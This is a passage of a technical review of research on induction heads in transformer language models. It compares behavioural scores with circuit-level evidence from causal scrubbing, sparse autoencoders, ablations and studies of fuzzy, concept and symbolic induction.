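In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the textbook circuit, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the combined figure is 35 percent. The errors in queries, keys and values seem to compound more or less independently, so the total can be this low even though each of the three claims is partly correct.

The 35 percent total doesn't measure how much of the circuit is correct, because scrubbing replaces the neglected routes with information about the wrong tokens, which may do more harm than removing them. When the Redwood researchers asked some of Olsson's co-authors to predict the result, they were roughly right, so the circuit's proponents had not believed it was complete.

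### Two comparisons

Adam Scherlis, also at Redwood, had reported a replication of the earlier work in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the difference in loss. Making the induction head attend to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches, or to the first token of the text when there was no match, recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10 percentage points.

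These figures look much better for the textbook account than 35 percent does, but Scherlis's test was easier. An idealised pattern specifies where the head attends, regardless of how the head works that out, and leaves the information it copies unchanged. It is fairer to compare Scherlis's results with the first two refinements, which also keep the textbook's tokens and then lengthen the match. Those recovered 62 and 76 percent, against Scherlis's 65 and 75. The tests differ too much for this similarity to be strong evidence, but both suggest that exact one-token matching accounts for roughly two thirds of what these heads do.

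Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested a Redwood model of the same design with a stricter measure. Causal scrubbing had compared average losses, so a hypothesis that made some predictions better and others worse could look accurate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead measured the absolute change in loss at each token, using ordinary web text without selecting tokens that suit induction. By this measure, the textbook circuit explained 28.2 percent. Adding the routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 percent, and adding a three-token window raised it to 55.2 percent.

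They looked at individual predictions to find what the hypothesis still missed. One induction head also promoted earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the current token matched anything. They call this parroting. In an article that mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and then reached "Newport" again, the full model predicted "Folk" by induction, but the actual next word was "Jazz". Elsewhere, the full model did better than the hypothesis at predicting that a name would come up again. Once the hypothesis allowed for parroting, it explained 73.5 percent. So even in a two-layer model without MLPs, a head with the right attention pattern and circuit did more than induction.

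### How well the scores agree with the weights

The evidence that the two original scores agree with the weights of small attention-only models comes from two comparisons. Olsson and colleagues compared the copying score with the eigenvalue statistic for the OV matrix, and the prefix-matching score with a measure built from W. To compute the measure built from W for a head, they first rated every earlier head by how consistently it attends to the previous token. They then calculated W for the head paired with each earlier one, averaged these matrices in proportion to the ratings, and took the trace of the result, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues.

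The agreement is good evidence that in those models, heads that score well on random tokens use the two-head circuit. But the second measure covers only K-composition with previous-token heads, and the models had no position information in the residual stream, so they could not have used GPT-2's other route. The two measures may not agree in a model that can use both routes.

MLPs cause a more basic difficulty. In an attention-only model, once the attention patterns are fixed, everything between the tokens and the logits is essentially linear, so a researcher can multiply the matrices along any route and get a fixed table of effects. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to everything at a position at once, so how "Mrs" affects a later key depends on what else is in the residual stream, and no single matrix W describes it. Olsson and colleagues computed the trace for models with up to 13 billion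 parameters, but it covers only the direct connections between heads and leaves out every route through an MLP. They said they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs.

The omitted routes can be important parts of the circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a small transformer that does the equivalent of induction, learning from its context how often each state follows another. Both the queries and the keys of its second attention layer depended on the first MLP, although that layer is usually assumed to read the first attention layer directly. The second attention layer's output also passed through the second MLP on the way to the prediction. A check of head-to-head weights would have missed much of this circuit.

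### Attempts in models with MLPs

Intervening on activations avoids the algebra. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Two heads attended from the repeated name to the token after its first occurrence. To test whether these were induction heads, the researchers looked for and found previous-token heads that fed into their keys. This is evidence of K-composition in a model with MLPs, though nobody has given these two heads a test as demanding as Redwood's. The researchers also proposed that duplicate-token heads copy positions, but did not have time to check whether those heads' OV matrices do so.

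Large models also may not fit the simple circuit in which one previous-token head feeds one induction head. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) found that swapping QK matrices among induction heads, or OV matrices among previous-token heads, did little harm to predictions. The heads apparently communicate through a shared subspace. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the OV circuits of several heads with previous-token behaviour in another model tended to use distinct subspaces, though it calls this evidence weak. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear how many previous-token heads a circuit check needs to include.

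Recent methods that split weights into simpler parts have not settled the matter either. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tests its method on an induction model with no MLPs and vectors of only 16 dimensions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) works with named heads from a larger model, but its probe for induction components still applies the behavioural test, this time to pieces of a head, by checking which are active on the second copy of a random sequence and not on the first.

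A paper can report a "circuit" without checking how it works. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a small induction circuit in every model tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Xu selects heads by their attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, then removes them and compares the damage with that from removing other heads in the same layers. This shows that the models need those heads for the task, although the three largest models got only 1 to 5 percent of the answers right before any heads were removed. It doesn't show how the heads find the token.

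The most direct attempt to identify induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs used another AI model. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three transformers to predict text one character at a time. Each had four layers of six heads, with about 7 million parameters in those layers. Kundu removed the embeddings and gave the remaining weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which could calculate with them but could not run the network. Claude multiplied out the QK and OV matrices and measured composition between heads. In all 15 runs, it named the head with the highest induction score. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had listed exactly the right heads in three similar models.

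Claude also made mistakes. In the model trained on Python code, it named three extra heads that scored below the cut-off and missed the strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer. It had concluded that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, as they are in the textbook circuit.

Kundu's result shows that the connections between heads can still be used to identify high-scoring heads when MLPs are present, at least in models this small. But the predictions were checked against the behavioural score, and the Redwood tests show that a head can score highly while much of what it does remains unexplained.

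### Two definitions under one name

By 2023, interpretability researchers were warning that "induction head" had acquired two definitions. The behavioural definition is based on tests with random tokens, while the mechanistic one requires a particular circuit, in the simplest case the pair of heads joined by K-composition. Heads that use the circuit will normally pass the behavioural test, but heads that work in some other way may pass it too.

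The behavioural definition is easy to apply and doesn't depend on a theory that may turn out to be wrong. It also suits the question of whether a model repeats sequences from its context. The mechanistic definition is harder to check, but it supports more predictions. If an induction head depends on a known previous-token head, researchers can predict what should happen when they remove the previous-token head, or what the induction head should do on text unlike the test. A score on random tokens gives much less basis for such predictions, because ordinary text gives a head many more things to respond to.

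The common mistake is to switch definitions halfway through an argument. A paper introduces induction heads as a circuit of two attention heads, cites the two-layer model where researchers worked it out, and then says that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. But researchers identified the heads in the second claim by their scores. A high score for a head in the 28th layer of a 10-billion-parameter model is no evidence that the two-layer circuit produces that score. Even in a two-layer model, that circuit recovered only 35 percent of what the heads contribute.

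## High-scoring heads that match on more than the current token

The usual definition of an induction head requires a match on only one token, as in [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. But in the test with repeated random tokens, only the first token of the second copy gives a single-token match. At the second token, the previous token matches too, and the match grows by one token at each later position. With 50-token copies, 49 of the 50 positions have a match of at least two tokens, so a head that ignored single-token matches could still score close to 1.

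### Longer prefixes

GPT-2 Small has a head that comes close to this. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many directions called features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many of these features had a simple meaning, such as "'board' comes next by induction". They then examined the ten features most closely tied to each of two induction heads in layer 5. The features for head 5.1 were active where at least two tokens matched, as in "ABC ... AB", while head 5.5 seemed to rely mainly on one matching token.

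Kissane and colleagues confirmed this without the autoencoders. On random tokens with a controlled number of matching tokens, head 5.1 gave the induction target less than 0.3 of its attention after a one-token match and more than 0.7 after longer matches. Head 5.5 gave it about 0.7 after a one-token match. They also took real examples of longer matches from the training data and replaced the earlier matching token with a random one, so that only the current token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

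Both heads would do well on the standard test, but they would behave differently at the second "Mrs" in the Harry Potter passage. Head 5.5 could find "D" there, but head 5.1 would do little until "Mrs D" had matched, because the words before the two instances of "Mrs" differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that both induction heads in their two-layer model matched on longer prefixes, so this difference between heads doesn't occur in every model.

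Most strong induction heads in a larger model also respond more to longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) tested Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and compared each head's attention on possible induction targets with its average attention at the same distance. Pooled over all heads, the token after a single matching token got 1.7 times the average attention, compared with 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. Of the 107 heads that gave single-match targets at least three times the average, 101 increased their attention by a factor of at least 1.5 as the match grew longer. One head in layer 18 went from 21 times the average to 176 times.

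In small models, a formula describes this behaviour. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depends on the two before it. The probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that an induction circuit can do this by giving each earlier position s a weight proportional to

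exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂)

Here m₁ is 1 if the token just before s is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, m₂ compares the token two places before s with the one before the current token. The model then predicts the token at each position s in proportion to that position's weight. Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 1, the text has reached "the old", and only four earlier phrases matter.

| Earlier phrase | Exponent | Share of attention | Share if β₁ and β₂ double |
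|---|---|---|---|
| the old mill | 3 | 64% | 86% |
| an old barn | 2 | 24% | 12% |
| the red cart | 1 | 9% | 2% |
| a wet dog | 0 | 3% | 0.2% |

As the β values grow, all the attention moves to the full match, and the head does only exact matching. At moderate values it also uses partial matches, which helps when a full match is rare or missing. The trained models used partial matches when these were informative, and gave more weight to phrases that shared the most recent token. When partial matches carried no information and the sequence began with a start marker, the models attended only to full matches and the marker.

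Oskin regards the Mistral-7B result as an example of the same rule in a model reading prose, but the result fits the rule only loosely. With equal β values, each extra matching token would multiply the attention by the same factor. In Mistral-7B, attention more than doubled with the second matching token and grew by only a fifth with the third and beyond. A head would show this pattern if it made little use of the third token back, or if it already gave the target most of its attention.

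### Choosing among several occurrences

When the input is two copies of a sequence, each token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence. In ordinary text, a token such as "the" or "Mrs" may have dozens, and induction heads differ in which earlier occurrences they use.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about evenly to all of them. A fourth also attended to all the repetitions, but to the tokens around the target as well. A four-copy test that sums attention over all correct targets could give the first three heads the same score.

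The researchers then scrambled the words in the third repetition. The two heads that had attended to all the repetitions almost stopped attending to the scrambled one, so even the head with evenly spread attention was using more than the current token.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, made the next token harder to predict from the current token alone. They identified induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models using the usual score on random tokens repeated twice. They then built sequences from a few blocks that contained the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third, so a head that attends evenly to every token that has followed "c" helps the model little.

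Some of the high-scoring heads, in later layers, came to attend to the successor from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. Others, in earlier layers, never did. Saanum and colleagues call the first group adaptive and the second static. The score used to select the heads does not distinguish between the two groups.

They also tried a natural sentence. Its narrator visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that after seeing the Alamo they realised how much they liked "San". A static head in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while an adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio". A longer literal match can't explain this, because the last "San" follows "liked" and neither of the earlier ones does. The model had to connect the Alamo with San Antonio, either from earlier in the sentence or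 from its training.

To find out how an adaptive head gets this information, Saanum and colleagues removed a previous-token head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of block. In the textbook circuit, it would have lost the ability to identify which tokens had followed the current one. The previous-token head must therefore have been carrying information about the wider context. Consistent with this, they also found that a simple classifier could predict from this head's output, with over 90 percent accuracy, whether the current block was of the same kind as the one before. Other heads presumably supplied the identity of the preceding token.

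Oskin compared such choices with a rule that uses only the text. The rule picks the earlier occurrence of the current token with the longest run of matching tokens before it. He selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B that read from earlier occurrences of the current token, using one half of the novels to choose them and the other to test them, then swapped the halves. The rule picked the same occurrence as the heads 44 percent of the time on one half and 51 percent on the other.

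In about a tenth of all cases, the heads' choice gave the right next token and the rule's did not. In most of these cases, the occurrence the heads used was not the latest one, and the token before it usually differed from the token before the current position. At "to pay the", for example, the heads used an earlier "to tell the" from the same scene, which was followed by "coach". Copying from the occurrence the heads attended to raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points over a fixed baseline, while the best rule based on text alone raised it by less than 1 point.

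This is good evidence that the heads use more than the length of the match, but it involves some selection. Cases where the heads beat the longest-match rule tend to have little matching text, and Oskin did not measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates. He also selected the heads by what they attend to, without a random-token test. Of the 13 heads he selected on both halves of the novels, four attend more to the earlier copy of the current token than to the token after it, which would not raise a prefix-matching score. The finding therefore covers a wider group than induction heads.

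### Three heads from a 40-layer model

All these heads still look for the current token or something close to it in the earlier text. Olsson and colleagues make a stronger claim about fuzzy induction, which allows a match between different tokens with similar meanings. As evidence, they presented three heads from their largest model, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. All three met their definition of an induction head.

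| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The layer of the third head is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues place it in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in their text. The web and arXiv versions both have this discrepancy.

On the Harry Potter passage, which ends by repeating its opening sentences, the literal copying head predicted the repeats of "Dursley" and "a small son", and then the repeated sentences.

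The prompt for the translation head repeats a sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. The English ends "that I've ever seen" and the French "que j'ai jamais vu". At "jamais" ("ever"), literal induction fails because the word has not occurred before. A head that matches by meaning can treat "ever" as the earlier occurrence, attend to "seen", and help the model predict "vu".

Olsson and colleagues found attention of this kind across the whole prompt. As the model processed the French and German, the head moved through the earlier versions of the sentence, attending to the word whose meaning should come next. It jumped where the word order differed. For example, the German puts "gesehen" ("seen") before "habe" ("have"), so the head has to go back to an earlier word.

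In some places, the head attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of the translation. Over the whole passage, its direct effect still favoured the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the head's output further.

The pattern-matching head had a made-up task. Each line of the prompt contains two words and a label from 0 to 3:

- a month and an animal: 0
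- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

The last line of the published example is "yellow lion", whose label should be 2. The word "lion" appears in four earlier lines, always after a month, so all four have the label 0. Literal induction would give the wrong answer, and so would a head like 5.1 that matches "lion" and the colon together. To find a 2, the head has to attend to lines that pair another colour with another animal, such as "purple frog".

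On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65 percent of its attention from the colons on the correct positions. If the four kinds of line are equally common, a head that matched only the colon and attended evenly to all earlier labels would reach about 25 percent, and one that matched only on whether the second word was an animal or a fruit would reach about 50 percent. To reach 65 percent, the head must use both words at least some of the time, though it is far from reliable.

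Olsson and colleagues say they found many induction heads that can translate, but they do not say how many, and they use these examples to argue that their general claim is plausible. They had no ablations for models of this size, so they could not show how much the model's translation depends on this head.

### A copying score of 0.20

The translation head's copying score of 0.20 looks too low for a head that is supposed to copy, partly because the scale starts at −1 rather than 0. A score of −1 means the head raises only the logits of other tokens in the sample, and a score of 1 means it raises only the logit of the token it attends to, so 0.20 is 60 percent of the way up the scale.

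The share of the logit increase that a score of 0.20 represents depends on the exact calculation. If the score rises linearly with the attended token's share, 0.20 corresponds to 60 percent. But the ratio's maximum of 0.5 before rescaling would make sense if Olsson and colleagues divided the attended token's increase by the sum of that increase and the total increase. In that case, 0.20 corresponds to about 43 percent. The same two calculations give roughly 90 to 95 percent for the literal copying head and 73 to 85 percent for the pattern-matching head.

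A head that raised all 25 tokens in the sample equally would give the attended token 4 percent of the total increase and score around −0.9. The translation head therefore does copy, but about half of what it adds goes to other tokens.

There are two plausible reasons for this. One is that the copying test lacked the start marker, which may have lowered this head's score. The other is that raising the logit of "seen" is a mistake in the middle of a French sentence. It would be more useful for the head to pass on the meaning of "seen" and let later layers find the French word, but the copying score does not measure that.

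The definition requires only that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to, so the translation head qualifies. It even ranks above the literal copying head if prefix matching is the only score used (0.85 against 0.75). But a strict threshold on copying might exclude it, and the evidence would then lack its main example of an induction head that translates.

### Rhymes in Claude Haiku 3.5

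In 2022, Olsson and colleagues could show where these heads attended but not what they were matching. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, provided a way to find out. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. The attention score before the softmax is a product of the two positions' residual streams, so it expands into a sum with one term for every pair of features:

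score = Σ_a Σ_b q_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K k_b

Here q_a is a feature at the attending position and k_b is a feature at the position it might attend to. The formula omits the bias and error terms. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features draw the head's attention to that position. A similar expansion of the OV circuit shows which features at the attended position raise which features in the output.

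In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built this into a tool for exploring attention heads. Users can plot all of a model's heads by measures such as layer or induction score, read the passages where a head is most active, and break down its attention between any two tokens into features. The Anthropic researchers used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, which is older than the company's current models.

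In one poem, a head with ordinary induction behaviour attended from the "'m" of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention was from "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

| Step | Literal induction | The rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature | The current token is X | An "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | The token after X | A line break after an "ee" sound |
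| Value feature | The current token is Y | The current token is a line break |
| Output feature | Say Y | Say a line break |

In the first two rows, which belong to the QK circuit, the head matches sounds where a literal induction head would match tokens. The last two rows, which belong to the OV circuit, have the same form in both columns. Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit, and that once the head attends to a position, it copies like a literal induction head. They found other fuzzy induction heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. They also describe a head that selects answers to questions and copies in much the same way.

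Literal copying would be enough in the rhyme, because the right output is the line break that the head attended to. In the translation example, the head attends to "seen" but the right output is "vu", so either the head or a later layer has to change the token. One worked example about line breaks does not show which of them does. Scherlis, commenting on the work of Olsson and colleagues, reported that the OV circuit of an induction head in a two-layer model also matched some tokens with similar meanings, which suggests that OV circuits do not always copy literally.

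The tool's induction score is the same kind of measure as the prefix-matching score, except that Luger and colleagues calculate it on ordinary text. It counts attention only where the current token has occurred before, so the attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" adds nothing to it. They found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally and those in the middle layers are fuzzier, but they had to look at the heads' behaviour to see this because the score did not track fuzzy induction.

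A score on ordinary text can miss fuzzy heads, but a score on random tokens should have a different weakness, because it can include fuzzy heads without showing that they are fuzzy. Random tokens rarely rhyme with or translate one another, so the best match for a token is usually an earlier copy of the same token. A fuzzy head that can also match identical tokens may then score as high as a purely literal one, as the translation head did.

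### Why one head does both

Olsson and colleagues suggested two reasons why the same head might both copy random tokens and match meanings. One is that the head follows a general rule of finding something similar earlier in the text and continuing in the same way. When the text repeats exactly, this rule produces literal copying, just as translating English into English would.

The other is that the same weights receive different inputs. The head matches tokens if it reads their embeddings, but if it reads the output of earlier layers, it can match anything those layers represent similarly, such as the same word in two languages.

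These explanations overlap, but removing the abstract features from a head's input could help distinguish them. The removal should also weaken exact matching if the head uses a single measure of similarity for everything, but exact matching should still work if token identity reaches the head by its own route.

The clearest evidence about the routes comes from Kamath and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of match drew the attention to "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the current position matched a feature for "token after 'Mary'" on "Sue", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched the same kind of feature there. The literal and abstract matches each added their own term to the attention score, and the researchers saw little interaction between the two kinds, such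 as the "Mary" feature matching the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sue".

Because of the softmax, adding to a position's score multiplies its attention weight. Suppose an exact match adds 3 to the score and a category match adds 2. Compared with a position that matches in neither way, a position with only an exact match gets about 20 times the weight, one with only a category match gets about 7 times, and one with both gets about 148 times. In ordinary text, an exact repetition usually matches in both ways, so it gets the most attention. Among random tokens, there is little to match except identity, so the head does literal induction. When the only match available is a rhyme or a translation, that more abstract match can determine where the head attends.

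In a second prompt from the same study, the text contains "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped doing induction and predicted generic names for aunts. The abstract feature was therefore necessary for what looked like a literal completion, which fits a general rule better than a separate mechanism for matching tokens.

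But the two prompts are hard to compare. In the second, the heads searched for any name as well as for names of aunts and uncles, and "Sally" was the only name in the prompt, so an exact match was hardly necessary. The researchers also intervened on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads at once, because other heads tended to compensate. The result is better evidence of how the model completed this sentence than of how a single head combines its two abilities.

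The study by Luger and colleagues is the 2026 work that bears most directly on the question, and it supports the second explanation. The rhyme and the literal case have the same structure but use different features in the query and key. The difference between layers also fits this explanation, because a head in an early layer has few abstract features to read. But fuzzy matching can begin early, since the translation head is in layer 7 of 40. The pattern-matching head can't serve as evidence here because its layer is uncertain.

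The models of D'Angelo and colleagues compare the context one token at a time, and each comparison tests whether two tokens are identical. Their result seems to favour a general rule, since exact matching is the limit of their formula as the β values grow, but the rule is flexible only about how many tokens must match. It explains why one head can use both long and short prefixes, but not why "gleam" should match "dream". The formula is itself a sum of separate terms inside an exponential, as in the "Aunt Mary" example.

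Oskin found a difference between exact and looser matches that fits either explanation. He asked models about an item hidden in a long text among three similar decoys. When the question used the item's own word, the models answered correctly about nine times in ten, at distances of 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. When the question only described the item, they did at least as well at 1,000 tokens but almost always failed at those long distances. Exact and looser matches may use separate routes with different ranges, or a single measure of similarity may give the description a lower score, high enough to find the item nearby but not among 128,000 tokens. Oskin tested whole models and did not trace the results to particular heads.

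The 2026 evidence moderately favours the view that the same weights read more abstract inputs, with token identity as one input among several. This evidence consists mainly of attributions for a few prompts in one model family. Luger and colleagues report no intervention on the rhyme features, and an attribution explains the score for one position without accounting for competition from all the others. There may also be few heads that copy both tokens and concepts, since *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports only "a few heads" in each model that seem to do both.

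A direct test would be to remove the sound features from the queries and keys of a head like the one in the poem, then run it on repeated random tokens. If its prefix-matching score stayed high, the head would have a separate mechanism for matching identical tokens, and the score would have been measuring only that mechanism.

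## Concept, semantic and symbolic induction heads

Researchers also use the name "induction head" for some heads that they found without using repeated random tokens. Three groups looked for heads that copy whole words (concept induction heads), follow an abstract pattern (symbolic induction heads) or link related words (semantic induction heads). The concept and symbolic induction heads are mostly different heads from those with high prefix-matching scores.

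### Copying a word at a time

Many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, can split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a literal induction head copies it one token at a time. That works for repetition but is awkward for translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* proposes that models also have heads that copy a whole word at once.

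The idea comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that leads directly to a word's meaning. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could still access words' meanings but could no longer use the route from letters to sounds. In the analogy, tokens correspond to letters.

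To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers build a prompt in two halves. The first half contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing". The second half repeats the random tokens and ends with "w", so the model should predict "ax". They make a corrupted prompt by replacing the first half with other random tokens. Then they run the model on the corrupted prompt while patching in one head's output from the original prompt, at the last random token before the second "w".

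At that position, the next token is "w", so a head that copies single tokens would be carrying "w". The concept copying score measures the effect one step later, on "ax":

concept copying score = average of P("ax", patched) − P("ax", corrupted)

The average is over 1,024 names and other terms, such as "Paul Chambers". A head that raises the probability of "ax" this early was probably copying the whole word. The token copying score uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the effect on the first random token.

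The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the others, and few heads ranked near the top on both. To check that the concept heads were not just copying several tokens ahead, the researchers measured the effect on the second token of a random sequence. The largest effects on that token were at least three times smaller than for real words.

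All these effects are small, however. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the next-best head. Researchers can use effects this small to rank heads, but they need other evidence to show that the heads matter.

When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its top token heads attend to "window", while its top concept heads attend to "ane". This fits earlier work, which found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

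The researchers also computed a version of the prefix-matching score that gives more weight to tokens with larger value vectors. It correlated with the token copying score at 0.63 in Llama-2-7B, but the top concept heads scored only about 0.20 on it. Crosbie and Shutova's cut-off of 0.3 would probably exclude them, though the two scores are not strictly comparable. The third-best token head in Llama-2-7B is one of the few that act as both token and concept heads, and it also attends to the ends of words.

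### Removing the token heads or the concept heads

The stronger evidence comes from ablation. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top token heads or the top concept heads with their averages over ordinary text. They gave each model a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list, which it had to continue. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. One version of the copying task used random tokens instead of words.

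Ablating Llama-2-7B's top token heads stopped it from copying random tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms and antonyms. Ablating its top concept heads made it worse at those three tasks, but it could still copy random tokens. It could copy English words in either case, since either kind of head is enough for that. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern, because each ablation spared the tasks that the other harmed.

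Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the concept heads did more harm to tasks that depend on meaning than to other tasks, but the effect of removing the token heads was less clear. A repeat of the experiment used only single-token words, to test whether the two groups of heads differed only in how they handle multi-token words. The pattern was the same but weaker, so token heads may help with translation when each word is a single token.

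With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't show how often it happens.

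Another experiment tested what information concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to output the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched function vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task that the examples demonstrate, the model kept the word but changed the language.

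This suggests how a model can attend to "seen" and write "vu", as in Olsson and colleagues' translation example. Concept heads supply the meaning, and function vector heads supply the output language. But the translation head in that example scored much higher on prefix matching than the concept heads in Llama-2-7B. Single-word translation in Llama-2-7B depends more on heads that the random-token test would mostly miss than on the heads it would find.

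Concept copying heads and function vector heads are not entirely distinct. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had the highest function vector score, by a large margin, though the two scores were only weakly correlated across all heads.

### Following an abstract pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that literal induction cannot solve. Each line of the prompt contains three items made of random tokens, arranged as ABA or ABB:

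- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

These lines follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under ABB it would be "ixe". The lines share only the separator token, so a literal induction head at the final separator would attend to the tokens that followed earlier separators and promote tokens from the wrong lines, such as "iac" and "ptest". Llama-3.1 70B solved 95 percent of these problems after two examples.

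Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace the tokens with symbols for their roles, such as A and B. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers then predict the next symbol, and retrieval heads in later layers look up the token that the symbol stands for.

To find the symbolic induction heads, they use a second prompt that has the same answer but the other rule:

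- ilege ^ iac ^ iac
- yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
- ixe ^ ks ^

This follows ABB, so the answer is still "ks", but now because "ks" is the second item in its line. The researchers run the model on the first prompt and patch in one head's output from the second, at the final separator. If the head carries the token "ks", nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the model should move towards "ixe", which is the second item in the first prompt. The causal mediation score measures this movement in logits:

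s = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] with the patch − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] without it

Suppose the logits are 12 for "ks" and 10 for "ixe" without the patch, and 11.5 and 10.5 with it. The "ixe" logit minus the "ks" logit goes from −2 to −1, so the score is 1, but "ks" still has the higher logit. The best heads in Llama-3.1 70B scored about 1. A single head can therefore shift the prediction in the expected direction without changing the answer.

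The heads that scored well attended from the final separator to the last items of the earlier lines. Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using these heads' outputs, and it was more than 98 percent accurate on tokens it had not been trained on. The outputs therefore carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on particular tokens, though they also retain some information about the tokens.

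The heads are also necessary. Removing heads from the highest score down soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only when almost all the model's heads were gone.

Yang and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis in 12 other models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had heads for each of the three stages and solved nearly every problem after ten examples. The GPT-2 models did poorly. In two of them, some heads passed the test for symbolic induction although none passed the test for abstraction, so passing the symbolic induction test does not establish that a model has all three stages. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found three heads in the first layer of another model that behave like symbol abstraction heads. This finding supports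 the first stage but does not test symbolic induction.

### Are these heads already known by other names?

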